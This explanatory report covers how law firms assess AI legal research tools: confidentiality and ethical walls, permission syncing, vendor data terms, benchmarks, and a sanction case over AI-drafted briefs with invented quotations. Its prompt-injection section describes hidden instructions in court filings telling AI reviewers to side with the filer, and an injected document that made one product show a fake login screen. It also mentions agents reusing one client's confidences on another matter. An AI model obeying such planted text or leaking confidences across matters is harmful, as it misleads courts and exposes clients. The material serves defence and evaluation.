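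Labels go out of date too, so the firm needs a rule for expiry. ABA Journal's *Existing methods of accessing knowledge will coexist with generative AI* suggests limiting the AI to final versions and restricting how far back it can search. But a three-year limit, for example, would remove the Minnesota memo, which is still useful for the 2022 agreement, and keep a memo from last spring that a court contradicted in the summer. It's better to give each memo an owner and a review date, and to review it early if the law changes. Peer to Peer also recommends making someone accountable for content from its creation to its disposal. The firm would therefore need to reassign a lawyer's memos when the lawyer leaves.

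The answer should clearly distinguish firm documents from public law. Separate headings are clearer than a small icon beside a citation, which is easy to miss. Wording such as "the firm concluded in 2021 that" is also clearer, and it gives readers a reason to ask what has happened since.

Finally, the firm should require a statute, regulation or court decision for every statement about the law, even when a memo supports it. A memo alone can support a statement about the firm's experience, such as how long a restriction its clients usually accept. If the assistant finds a memo but no primary law, it should report that and stop.

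The rule would have made the assistant search for Minnesota law on non-compete clauses, and it would probably have found section 181.988. But it could also have found a 2019 decision enforcing such a clause. That decision may still be good law for older agreements and carry no citator warning, so it would satisfy the rule and still give the wrong answer for a 2024 agreement. The assistant therefore needs the date the employee signed, and should ask the lawyer for it if it wasn't provided.

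## Protecting client confidences and handling untrusted documents

A lawyer at that Minneapolis firm might search for non-compete advice, and the assistant could quote or summarise a letter to a client whose file she isn't allowed to open. Even a reply that a relevant letter exists but is off limits would give her some information about the file. If the file carries the name of a company that is secretly preparing to sell itself, showing her the name would be enough to breach the client's confidence.

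The duty of confidentiality forbids lawyers, with limited exceptions, from revealing information about a client's case without the client's informed consent. Legal privilege lets clients keep their communications with a lawyer about legal advice out of evidence. Confidentiality is far broader than privilege, as Best Lawyers points out, so a document that isn't privileged may still need to be kept from most of the firm. A conflict of interest arises when a lawyer's duty to one client clashes with a duty to another client, past or present.

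Firms manage some conflicts of interest with an information barrier, also called an ethical wall, which keeps certain lawyers away from a matter. Pereyra (2026), in *Agents and Ethical Walls*, gives the example of a partner who joins from a competing firm with knowledge of an opposing client. If the barrier fails, a court can disqualify the whole firm from the case. Pereyra co-founded Harvey, which sells a product that enforces such barriers.

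### When the software checks permissions

A search tool can enforce permissions by copying each document's access list into the index along with its text. Microsoft describes this design for Azure AI Search, a service companies use to build search tools. The software extracts permissions from SharePoint when it first takes in the documents, and later compares them with the user's groups. This is fast, but the copied list is only as current as the last update.

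The alternative is to check permissions in the document management system at every query. Harvey's iManage search signs in as the individual user, and iManage never returns a document that user can't see. iManage's own assistant also applies permissions at query time, according to Legal Futures' *A new era for finding answers in iManage*. But a firm that copies its documents into Vault for better search results must maintain a second set of permissions.

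Checking permissions only when someone opens a document is too late if the tool has already shown them text from it. Henchman's *Database review*, a help page for LexisNexis's Lexis Create DMS, describes a tool that finds clauses in a firm's past contracts. By default, users can read clauses from every contract the software has processed. iManage, the document management system, blocks them only when they try to open a full contract they aren't allowed to see. Henchman presents this as a safe way for junior lawyers to learn from earlier work. That may be true for boilerplate, but an unusual indemnity can identify both the client and the deal.

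A firm can have the product mirror iManage's permissions instead, which may require extra rights for the account that connects the two systems. But the product copies permissions for a whole matter at a time, so a firm that restricts single documents within a matter should check whether those restrictions carry over.

### A barrier that goes up at noon

Suppose an assistant copies permissions at 2 a.m. every night. At 10 a.m. on Tuesday, an associate asks it to summarise a settlement memo. At noon, the firm discovers that she advised the opposing company in her last job, and it bars her from the case.

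| Time | Search with a live check | Search with copied permissions | Her saved summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 11 a.m. | Finds the memo | Finds the memo | Readable |
| Tuesday, 3 p.m. | Doesn't find it | Still finds it | Readable unless the product rechecks access |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. | Doesn't find it | Doesn't find it | Readable unless the product rechecks access |

The copied permissions are wrong for 14 hours. If barriers went up at random times, the permissions would be wrong for an average of 12 hours with a nightly copy and 30 minutes with an hourly one. The delay also means that a lawyer who joins the case at noon can't find its documents until Wednesday.

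Software can narrow the gap by filtering with the copied list and then rechecking the few dozen best results against the live system. The recheck would protect the memo on Tuesday afternoon, but it wouldn't help the lawyer who has just joined, because the first filter would already have removed the documents he needs.

Answers, summaries, tables and drafts are new documents, so updating their sources doesn't necessarily update them. Harvey's *Folder Uploads and One-Way Sync* explains that folders synced to Vault update once a day, but review tables built from them (grids of points extracted from each document) keep referring to the old versions.

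### Sharing, folders and memory

Intapp sells software that enforces information barriers, which keep lawyers at a firm from seeing files on certain matters. Intapp says more than 70 of the 100 highest-earning US law firms use it. In a scenario Intapp describes, a lawyer pulls case documents into a shared AI workspace and invites a colleague from the other side of a barrier. The document management system still blocks the colleague from the original files, but the colleague can read their contents in the workspace.

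Harvey's *Ethical Walls* (2026), a July release note, announces a link to Intapp, the system from which Harvey copies a firm's information barriers. Harvey typically picks up changes within minutes and blocks users from sharing restricted material with colleagues the barriers exclude. If a firm adds a barrier after material has been shared, Harvey withdraws access, but it can't control what people send by email.

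The check depends on a client-matter number attached to the conversation or folder. According to Harvey's guide for administrators, attaching a number is optional unless the firm turns on a second setting. That setting covers conversations, vaults and review tables, but users can still share playbooks and some other items without a number. Intapp states that Harvey blocks access whenever it can't confirm permission. But the software has no barrier to look up for an item without a number, so a firm should test whether Harvey blocks access to such items.

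Connecting a tool to too broad a folder can expose confidential files that nobody meant to share. Harvey's *Connecting Your DMS* describes a daily sync from a SharePoint folder to a knowledge base for a large team. If someone saves a partner's pay letter in that folder by mistake, the next sync could make it searchable. Lexis Create DMS lets firms exclude files by name, such as any containing "invoice", but that filter would miss a file called "March bill". In CoCounsel, links to document management systems are active by default, according to Thomson Reuters' *Manage connectors*, so an administrator should review the links before staff use them.

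An assistant that remembers earlier work can also expose client confidences. An agent might learn a client's lowest acceptable price on one matter, then help the same lawyer negotiate for someone else. Pereyra argues that a lawyer would recognise the conflict and decline the work, whereas an agent will use whatever context it has. He recommends confining each agent to a single matter and having it "fail closed", meaning it skips any document it can't confirm belongs to that matter. The work may then be less complete, but the added protection seems worth it.

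Harvey's descriptions of memory are hard to reconcile. Pereyra writes that agents are valuable because they remember what they found yesterday. *Your Data, Your Control* (Scott, 2026), which Harvey published eight days later, says that customer information does not persist between sessions. They may be describing different features. A buyer should ask which features have memory and whether it is tied to the user, the matter or the firm. Memory tied to the user is the riskiest kind, since most lawyers work on several matters at once.

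### Two lawyers, two answers

Permissions also affect whether an answer is right. Suppose a colleague updated the firm's 2021 non-compete memo after Minnesota changed its law, but saved the update in a restricted client file. A lawyer on that client's team who asks about a 2024 agreement learns that the clause is void. If a lawyer without access to the file asks the same question, the assistant finds only the 2021 memo and may give an outdated answer.

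The two lawyers might not find out why their answers differ, because Harvey's iManage search leaves out any document behind a barrier. That protects the client, since a message such as "three documents withheld" would reveal that the firm has relevant files. A safer notice would appear on every answer, whether or not the search withheld anything, and say that the search covered only documents the reader can open. The firm could also put the legal analysis in a shared memo with the client's facts removed.

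A search can also miss documents the lawyer is allowed to open if it filters by permission after ranking. If it takes the 50 best matches and then removes 45 that she can't open, she gets five results, even if hundreds of permitted documents ranked just below the fiftieth. Filtering before ranking avoids this.

### Instructions inside other people's documents

Because a language model receives the user's question and the retrieved documents together, it can't reliably distinguish the user's words from those in the documents. The model may therefore follow a sentence in an opponent's filing as if it were the user's instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

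In July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit, filed a motion with hidden text telling any AI that reviewed it to agree with him. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) reported that this was believed to be the first documented attempt of its kind on a US court. Judge Walter Spader spotted the text on a printout and ordered Elliott to file on paper and in person. The text had no effect because Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings.

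*The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (Lee and Wood, 2026) compares this with two other incidents. In May 2026, a Brazilian labour court found that two lawyers had hidden an instruction to the court's AI system in a filing. The system flagged the passage before the model processed it, and the court fined the lawyers about $16,000. The third incident involved Vincent, a commercial research product from vLex. In December 2025, security researchers at PromptArmor showed that text in an uploaded document could make Vincent display a fake login screen, which would have sent the user's password to an attacker. vLex fixed the flaw. PromptArmor's report, *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)*, states that the researchers did not find data leaking from one customer to another.

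Lee and Wood conclude that the danger depends on whether anything screens a document before the model reads it, and on what the product can do with the model's output. The first defence is therefore to screen documents as they enter the system. According to Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge*, CoCounsel converts imported Word and PDF files with optical character recognition, which captures only text that a person could see. This is a good defence against hidden text, but it doesn't deal with a visible instruction on page 900 of an opponent's documents, which a human might never read.

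Products can also label retrieved text as material to analyse, and engineers can train models not to follow instructions in it. This helps, but it still depends on the model treating the text as labelled. Limits on what the assistant can do are more reliable. If it can't send email, instructions in a document can't make it send one, and if it can open only one matter, an opponent's document can't make it open another client's files. Harvey's iManage search makes users pick a matter or folder first by default, though a firm can let users search everything they have permission to see.

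Human approval matters most before an irreversible step. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tells lawyers not to let an agent send client information outside the firm without appropriate safeguards and human review. Logs let a firm work out after an attack which document the model read and what it did next, but they don't prevent the attack.

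### What happens to data at the vendor

A firm that sets its own permissions correctly still depends on the vendor's security. *How I Reverse Engineered a Billion-Dollar Legal AI Tool* (2025) describes a flaw at Filevine that exposed more than 100,000 confidential files. The researcher reported it in October 2025, and Filevine allowed the disclosure.

The best-known worry is that AI tools will be trained on client information. Best Lawyers explains that a tool that learns from its users' material may reuse a client's information in other cases, inside or outside the firm. Even a private model trained on one firm's files could therefore breach that firm's internal information barriers. In *DMS Integration*, LexisNexis promises that it never uses customer data to train AI models.

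Promises about retention need closer reading because several companies may hold a copy of the data. According to Scott, the model companies that Harvey uses delete the data as soon as they produce a response. Harvey itself keeps uploaded files for a period the customer sets, counted from either upload or last use. Its engineers can access customer data only if a customer requests or requires it, for example to investigate a support request.

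The companies involved can change during a contract. In April 2026 Harvey added Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In February it had offered customers a new outside provider, Parallel, for web searches. A web search sends the user's question outside the product, and since October 2025 Harvey has shown a warning not to include anything sensitive. The warning is sensible because a question such as "Can Acme's chief executive be prosecuted for backdating?" itself reveals a confidence.

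Harvey stores uploaded files in the customer's region. A file stored in Germany could still be processed elsewhere, so a firm whose clients restrict where their data may go should also ask where the model runs. Customers can hold their own encryption key, and revoking it makes the stored data unreadable even to Harvey. Intapp advertises an audit log showing which information barrier governed Harvey's behaviour and when the two systems last synced. A court deciding whether to disqualify a firm would want that evidence.

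Bar associations expect lawyers to examine these terms for themselves. California's guidance requires lawyers to do more than rely on "generalized marketing assurances", and suggests consulting security experts where necessary. WSBA's *Advisory Opinion* (2025), from Washington State, says a vendor's promise of confidentiality is enough only if its terms meet the lawyer's own duty. An Alabama opinion summarised by the National Law Review lists what to find out before entering client information: whether the vendor keeps prompts or trains on them, who can see them, how the vendor secures the data and what the contract commits it to. The Alabama State Bar describes these as existing duties applied in a new setting.

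### Tests with dummy matters

A firm can check most of these points without risking a real client's information. It needs two invented clients, a few documents containing made-up names and phrases that occur nowhere else, and test accounts with different permissions.

1. From an account without access, ask for a planted phrase, then for a summary of the matter, then whether the firm acts for the invented client. Ask the same about a name that appears in no document. If the replies differ, the product is revealing that the matter exists.
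2. Put an account behind a barrier at noon and repeat the search every 15 minutes until the documents disappear. Then lift the barrier and time how long they take to return.
3. While the barrier is up, reopen that account's old conversations, saved summaries, review tables and shared links.
4. Give the assistant a distinctive fact in one matter. Using the same account, start work on the other matter and ask a question that the fact would help to answer.
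5. Try to share a conversation that has no matter number with an account behind the barrier.
6. Put a fake salary letter in a synced folder and see who can find it the next day. Then delete it and check when it stops appearing.
7. Ask the vendor for the results of its own prompt injection tests, or hire a security team to run some. Confirm that the assistant stops for approval before it sends, files or deletes anything.
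8. Get the logs and look for every one of these attempts, including those that the product blocked.

During a trial, the firm should not assume that launching the tool to a small group limits which documents people can find. Microsoft warns that, in its iManage connector, publishing to a limited audience controls who sees the Copilot experience, while a separate setting controls who can retrieve the documents. The firm should rerun the tests whenever the vendor adds a memory feature or a new connection, because either can create a risk that didn't exist when the product passed.

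## Testing a product before relying on it

Testing a product's legal answers takes more judgement than testing whether it leaks information between accounts. A firm can test for leaks by planting a made-up phrase in a dummy matter and checking whether it appears in the wrong account. To test legal answers, someone who already knows the right answer has to read a response that may run to several pages and decide whether a small mistake matters.

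Researchers and vendors have published several tests of legal AI. The most thorough test of Lexis and Westlaw dates from 2024, and many of the newer tests measure language models rather than the research products built around them.

### The 2024 test of Lexis and Westlaw

Magesh and colleagues wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly on March 22, 2024, before putting any to the products. This kept them from later dropping questions the products had answered well.

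Eighty of the questions covered general legal research, including 20 practice questions for the bar exam. Another 70 depended on a place or date, such as the one about commuting in the Sixth Circuit, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote a particular 1994 opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have fallen on someone's solar panels.

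The researchers marked every response by hand as accurate, hallucinated or incomplete. A response was incomplete if the product refused to answer or gave no sources. They were lenient about partial answers, counting a response as correct if what it said was right but covered only part of the question.

To check the marking, a fourth person labelled 48 of the responses without seeing the original labels, and agreed with 85.4 percent of them. Some agreement would happen by luck, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

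kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two careful markers had a kappa of 0.77, which is good for legal marking and implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 37 percent of the responses. They still disagreed on about one response in seven.

| Product (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
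| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 19% | 175 words |

GPT-4, which answered without searching any sources, hallucinated on about 43 percent of the questions. All three legal products hallucinated less often, but partly because they answered less often. Among complete responses, about half of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were hallucinated, along with 44 percent of Westlaw's and 21 percent of Lexis+ AI's. The researchers concluded that when the two Thomson Reuters products answered, they weren't significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

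Westlaw's answers were also the longest. If its product had made as many errors per word as Lexis+ AI, roughly 26 percent of its answers would have contained an error. Length could explain a little over half of the gap between the two, although a lawyer still has to check the extra text.

The products also handled some questions well. When asked about a six-year time limit for certain whistleblower claims, Lexis+ AI explained that the question was out of date and cited the statute that Congress had since amended.

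### The dispute over the results

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, had no results for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had not given the researchers access to it. They instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only the company's practice guides. Critics objected that this was the wrong product for general research. Thomson Reuters did market the guides for that purpose, but the objection was reasonable for questions that need case law. The company then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw product, which they tested between May 23 and 27, and its hallucination rate was much higher than that of Ask Practical Law AI.

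Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, replied that the company's own testing showed about 90 percent accuracy on the kinds of questions customers ask. LexisNexis replied that its promise of hallucination-free citations covered only the links.

Both accuracy figures for Westlaw could be right. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, and they say their rates don't estimate how often a typical query goes wrong, since only the vendors know what lawyers usually ask. But an outsider can't assess the 90 percent figure without seeing the questions and how the answers were marked. The study shows that searching real legal sources had not eliminated hallucinations, although some of the marketing had claimed it had.

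The rates are now out of date. Lexis+ AI's responses were already changing while the researchers were testing it, and Deep Research and Protégé have since replaced the versions in the table. The researchers also warn about leakage. They could test these products only by typing the questions into the vendors' own systems, so a vendor could fix those particular errors without fixing their cause. A good score on the same 202 questions today would therefore be weak evidence that a product is reliable.

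### Vals AI's comparison with lawyers

*VLAIR* (2025), a report by the AI testing company Vals AI, compared four products (Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT) with human lawyers on 200 questions about US law. Large law firms, including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith, supplied the questions and reference answers. A US law firm provided the lawyers, who had research experience. They had two weeks to answer and could use any tool except generative AI.

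At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing who or what had produced it. They scored accuracy, authoritativeness (whether valid sources support the answer) and appropriateness (whether a lawyer could send it straight to a colleague or client). Vals AI combined the three:

score = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.4 × authoritativeness + 0.1 × appropriateness

The four products scored between 74 and 78 percent, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. Counsel Stack scored highest by a small margin. ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialist products, at 80 percent, but the specialist products averaged 6 points higher for authoritativeness. ChatGPT, which had web search, beat them on authoritativeness only for questions that needed the latest information.

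This was a good result for the products, but the lawyers' score of 69 percent reflects marks lost for leaving out points that the model answers included. Their answers were shorter, which a client might prefer. The lawyers also had fewer zeros than the products and scored higher on four of the ten types of question.

Two figures in the report are hard to reconcile with the published averages. The products outscored the lawyers on 150 questions by an average of 31 points, while the lawyers led by an average of 9 points on the questions they won. Over 200 questions, that would give the products an overall lead of about 21 points, but the lead is only 5 to 9 points according to the published averages, which seem safer to rely on.

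The weights allow a completely wrong answer with excellent citations and a pleasant layout to score 50 percent, and a correct answer with no sources to score 60. A firm that cares mainly about correct answers should look at the accuracy score on its own.

The 14-point drop on questions involving several jurisdictions is based on 14 questions, and ChatGPT's scores didn't drop. One of the 14 asked for a 50-state survey. Counsel Stack timed out, and Alexi summarised a secondary source that didn't cover every state. The lawyers and ChatGPT got the substance right but cited only a handful of sources. Vals AI points out that using a tool designed for surveys should produce much better results than typing a single question.

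Vals AI also made the task easier by telling the tool in each question which law to search. A lawyer who forgets to set the jurisdiction wouldn't get that help. ChatGPT sometimes earned partial credit when it couldn't find a source and answered from memory, a practice many firms would want to discourage.

The biggest gap is in which vendors took part. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* (2025) pointed out that the market leaders were absent. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Practice Source's *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published* relays a report that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. This doesn't show that the vendor did badly, but a ranking that allows withdrawals will tend to make the remaining products look better. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its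 customer.

Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on the kind of research a junior associate would do across US law, giving them a case law search, a web search and a way to open documents. By November 5, its leaderboard ranked more than 90 models, and the lowest score was zero. Because the benchmark supplies its own search tools, it can help a buyer judge the model inside a product, but not the vendor's index or search.

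### A trial with people

All of these tests score the software's unedited answer. In practice, a lawyer reads the answer, discards some of it and rewrites the rest, which could remove errors or let them through.

Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) measured the work people produce with AI in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial. Upper-level law students completed six legal tasks using vLex's Vincent AI, OpenAI's o1-preview model or no AI, assigned at random. Both tools improved the quality of the work. Productivity, which combines quality and time, rose on five of the six tasks, by 38 to 115 percent with Vincent and 34 to 140 percent with o1-preview.

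Students who used Vincent submitted about as many hallucinations as students who used no AI, while those who used o1-preview submitted more. This is some of the best evidence for the vendors' case, since Vincent retrieved legal sources and o1-preview did not. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the better students got the better tool. But the participants were students working on set tasks, and an experienced lawyer might save less time or catch more mistakes. The trial also tested models that are now several generations old.

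### Harvey's research benchmark

In March 2026 Harvey introduced BigLaw Bench: Research, a set of difficult problems in US case law that it built with a data company, Snorkel AI. In one problem, the chief executive of a hydrogen truck company has boasted about having working prototypes, but the company's internal documents contradict those claims. The model being tested has to search for the law and assess whether shareholders could sue for fraud after the share price falls 45 percent.

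Harvey selected problems that leading models couldn't solve even with web search. That is a sensible way to track progress, but a model's score on these problems wouldn't show how often it fails on ordinary research. The announcement gives no scores.

Most usefully for a buyer, Harvey found that answers were generally unhelpful if they met less than 60 percent of the marking criteria. Above that, an answer with slightly wrong analysis could still be worth having if it cited the main cases, because they gave the lawyer somewhere to start.

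### The Legal Agent Benchmark and all-pass scoring

Two months later Harvey adopted a far stricter standard. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas, with more than 75,000 marking criteria, about 60 per task. Each task gives an AI agent a folder of documents and a short instruction, like one a partner would give an associate.

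In one example, a fictional software company is about to be sold for $458 million. The agent has to find every contract that lets the other party cancel or renegotiate when the company changes hands, then write a memo for the board. The folder holds eight important contracts mixed with other papers. The task includes nine planted legal issues and 57 criteria for marking the memo, such as whether it adds up the total amount at risk.

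Under all-pass scoring, the agent gets credit only if it meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that identifies eight of ten risks isn't 80 percent useful, because one of the two it missed could change the price of the deal.

Scores fall sharply under strict marking, which counts a task as complete only if the agent meets every criterion. An agent with a 96.3 percent chance of meeting each of 60 criteria would complete only about 10 percent of its tasks (0.963^60) if its failures were independent. Harvey (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.7 percent on the original BigLaw Bench and 2.5 percent on the new benchmark.

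| Test | Highest all-pass score | Criteria met by that model |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, 7.1% | – |
| Artificial Analysis, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 14.2% | 93.6% |
| Vals AI, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon, 27.1% | 96.3% |
| Artificial Analysis, version 1.1, late 2026 | Astra for Law 6.2, 20.8% | 94.4% |

The May figure comes from *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026). The July figure comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company. In July, 13 of the 28 models it tested had completed no tasks. The latest results are in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*.

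Scores have risen, but the table can't show exactly how much of the rise is due to better models, because the tests also changed. Between versions, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could have met. Under all-pass scoring, an agent fails a task if it misses any criterion, so as many as 17 of the 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private for testing could have been impossible to pass.

With only 120 tasks, small differences in rank mean little. Gemini 4 Argon scored 27 percent, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and the second- and third-place models both scored 25 percent. One of them, Muse Ember, cost 12 cents a task, compared with $10.55 for Argon.

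The two November leaderboards also give different results, because Artificial Analysis checks each piece of work against the source documents and gives it no credit if it contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Muse Spark 1.3 met 96 percent of the criteria, more than the overall leader, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored only 8.9 percent. A marking scheme that lists only what an answer should contain will miss anything the model has made up.

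All-pass scoring, which gives a zero to work that fails any criterion, is useful for deciding whether work can leave the office without review. It is too harsh for a lawyer who will review the work anyway, because the criteria cover formatting as well as legal risks. A memo that fails only on a heading gets the same score as one that misses the biggest contract. The share of criteria met is more informative for that lawyer, as long as someone also counts the false statements.

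### Why a model's score isn't a product's score

In Vals AI's run of the benchmark, the agents had no internet access and worked only with the files in the folder. They therefore could not make errors caused by an index that lacked *Jones v. Gelb*, a jurisdiction menu set to the wrong state or a citator a week out of date. The benchmark tests whether a model can find and use information in the files it is given, which is one part of what a research assistant does.

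A strong model in a product with a poor index can therefore give worse answers than a weaker model with a good index. The benchmark can't detect the harm from a poor index or the benefit of a good one. These runs tested other companies' models using a simple set of tools for reading, searching and writing files. They didn't test Harvey's product, even though the benchmark has Harvey's name.

A later addition to *LAB* (Pereyra and Grupen, 2026) is closer to searching a firm's own documents. It has 250 tasks that require an agent to search 9,288 files from 266 client matters at an invented law firm, Calderwood & Harkness. A buyer could learn more about searching memos and precedents from these tasks than from the ones with small folders, although a real firm's files are likely to be messier.

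Harvey says it also trains its own model on tasks structured like the benchmark's, each with a partner's instruction, a client's files and an expert marking scheme. That should make the model better at this kind of work, but a high score would then be weaker evidence about tasks with a different structure.

Independent results for the large vendors' current products are much harder to find. The 2026 tests described earlier cover Westlaw and Lexis, but only for 50-state surveys, and in 2025 Allens did not publish its own tests of such products. In the forum thread *Found a benchmark report on GPT sol, Harvey and Lucio AI*, an anonymous user wrote that Harvey had scored 7.8 percent on a Singapore benchmark, compared with 39.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The user didn't explain the questions or the marking, so the claim is worth following up but is not a reason to reject Harvey.

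### Designing an in-house test

A firm knows what its lawyers ask, so it can run a better test for its own purposes than any of these. It should first check the trial agreement. Magesh and colleagues found that legal AI products have far more restrictive conditions of use than AI systems in other fields, so the firm needs written permission to test the product and keep the results.

The best test questions come from research that the firm's lawyers recently finished and checked, with client details removed. It's better to draw the questions at random from a list of past requests than to ask people to nominate them, because people will remember the unusual ones. The firm should divide the list first by jurisdiction and then by the type of source that supplies the answer: statutes, regulations, court decisions, agency guidance or the firm's own documents. As in the coverage audit, the mix of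 questions should match the firm's work.

Two hundred questions give a useful overall error rate but not a reliable rate for every group. If ten groups have 20 questions each and a product gets two wrong in one group, its plausible error rate there is anywhere from about 3 to 30 percent. The firm should add questions to the few groups where a mistake would do the most harm, then weight the results to get an overall rate.

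One lawyer writes a short answer key for each question, with the correct conclusion, the authorities a good answer needs, any acceptable alternatives and the date on which the answer was right. A second lawyer checks the key before anyone sees the products' answers. Keys still contain mistakes. Vals AI had to discard a question that named the wrong jurisdiction, an error that the lawyers and three of the four products had flagged. If a product's answer shows that the key is wrong, the markers should correct the key and re-mark every product's answer to that question.

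About one in ten test questions should have no answer in the index. Some can depend on decisions that the coverage audit found missing from the vendor's collection, and others can ask about an invented judge or a point that no court has decided. The assistant should get full marks on these questions for reporting that the search found nothing, and no marks for a confident answer. On the other questions, a refusal is a failure, but it should be recorded separately from wrong answers because a lawyer can see it immediately.

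Tests should use the settings that lawyers will have. Some questions are worth running without choosing a jurisdiction, since busy people will do that too. Answers can vary between attempts, so Vals AI submitted every question at least three times. Running 200 questions three times shows how consistent the product is, but it isn't equivalent to testing 600 different questions, because a product that fails on a topic once will probably fail on it again.

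Before marking, someone copies the answers into plain documents and removes logos, product names and distinctive symbols. The citations must stay in full so that the markers can look them up in a service independent of the products. Two people mark each answer separately, and a third settles serious disagreements. Calculating kappa, a measure of agreement between the markers, on the first 30 or so answers will show whether the instructions are clear enough to continue.

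The markers record four scores for each answer and don't combine them.

| Score | What the marker checks | What a low score calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How many of the authorities in the key are in the index, looked up by citation | Another source, or a request to the vendor |
| Retrieval | Of those in the index, how many the assistant found | Different wording, filters or search settings |
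| Accuracy | Whether the conclusion is right for that court and date, with no false statements | Limits on what lawyers use the product for |
| Support | Whether each cited source supports the sentence it is attached to | More time for reading sources |

Suppose a question needs three cases, the index has two of them and the assistant finds one. Coverage is 67 percent (two of three) and retrieval is 50 percent (one of two). If the answer is correct anyway, an accuracy score alone would not show that it was correct by luck and that the product may get the next question of the same kind wrong.

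Markers should also separate material errors from minor ones, as Artificial Analysis does. A wrong filing deadline is more likely to lead to a claim against the firm than a wrong middle initial. It also helps to record how long each answer takes to check, because a product that saves 40 minutes of research but adds 35 minutes of checking saves only five minutes overall.

### Comparing two products

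Suppose product A makes an error on 17 percent of 200 questions and product B on 12 percent of a different 200. The difference is 5 points, which looks like a good reason to buy B. To see how much of it could be luck, the firm calculates the standard error of the difference, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and n is the number of questions each product answered:

standard error = √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂ × (1 − p₂) ÷ n)

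The standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 points, either side of the result, from −2 to 12. The data are therefore compatible with anything from A being slightly better to B being much better. If the products are tested on separate sets of questions, each would need a much larger set, about 770 questions, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points.

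Giving both products the same 200 questions is much more efficient than giving each a separate set. Some questions are hard for any product, and with separate sets, one product may happen to get more of them. With a shared set, the difference in scores depends only on the questions that one product gets right and the other gets wrong.

In this example A makes 34 errors and B makes 24. Suppose 20 of those errors are on the same questions. That leaves 14 questions that only A got wrong and 4 that only B got wrong. Writing b and c for those two numbers and n for the number of questions, the standard error becomes:

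standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

The standard error is now about 2.1 points, and the interval runs from roughly 1 to 9 points. The error rates haven't changed, but the evidence now favours B. How much the interval narrows depends on how many errors the two products share. If they shared only four, which is about what chance would produce, the interval would be as wide as before.

The firm can also read the 18 disagreements in the shared set, which may matter more than the interval. If B's four errors were all missed deadlines and A's 14 were all mistakes about which judge wrote an opinion, the firm might sensibly choose A.

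A test result applies only to the versions tested. The firm should repeat the test when the vendor changes the model, the search or the collection, and at regular intervals in case the vendor doesn't announce a change. About 50 questions should stay the same each time, so that the firm can easily spot answers that used to be right and are now wrong. The rest should be new, because the law will have changed and the vendor's systems will already have received the old questions. The firm should also check the answer keys for the 50 repeated questions, since an apparent new error may be the first sign that a court has changed the rule.

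## Checking an answer before using it in advice or in court

A lawyer has to check each answer before a client or a judge relies on it, because a tool with a low error rate on 200 test questions can still get the next one wrong. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit dealt with a lawyer who had not properly checked a draft from CoCounsel.

### *United States v. Farris*

John Farris pleaded guilty in a federal court in Kentucky. The judge found that he had played a leading role in drug trafficking, which counted towards a longer sentence, and Farris appealed that finding. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, filed a main brief and a reply. According to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), the judges' first clue that AI had been used was the main brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

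They then found three quotations that didn't appear in the cited sources. One supposedly came from the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines, and the others from two real Sixth Circuit decisions, *Washington* and *Anthony*. Howe had also misstated both decisions. He wrote that the court had reversed the increase for a leading role in *Washington*, but the court had upheld it. In *Anthony* the court did set the increase aside, but over a counting question that was irrelevant to Farris. The defendant in *Anthony* had also conceded that he directed and supervised others.

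Howe admitted the errors. He said that a staff member had uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel to create a first draft, which he then worked on for six hours. He had followed the same process for the reply. His office had acquired CoCounsel in August 2025, and he wasn't familiar with it.

The court held that lawyers must verify the citations and legal statements they submit, whatever tools they use, and warned that this includes tools from trusted legal technology companies. The cases were real, but that was no defence. Howe had also failed in his duty to supervise, because he left "staff" to oversee the AI's work instead of doing it himself or having another lawyer do it.

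The judges gave the lawyer credit for his candour and for a 40-year career without discipline. They still removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him to the circuit's chief judge for possible discipline. They also sent the opinion to the Kentucky Bar Association. Farris had to wait while a new lawyer started the briefs again.

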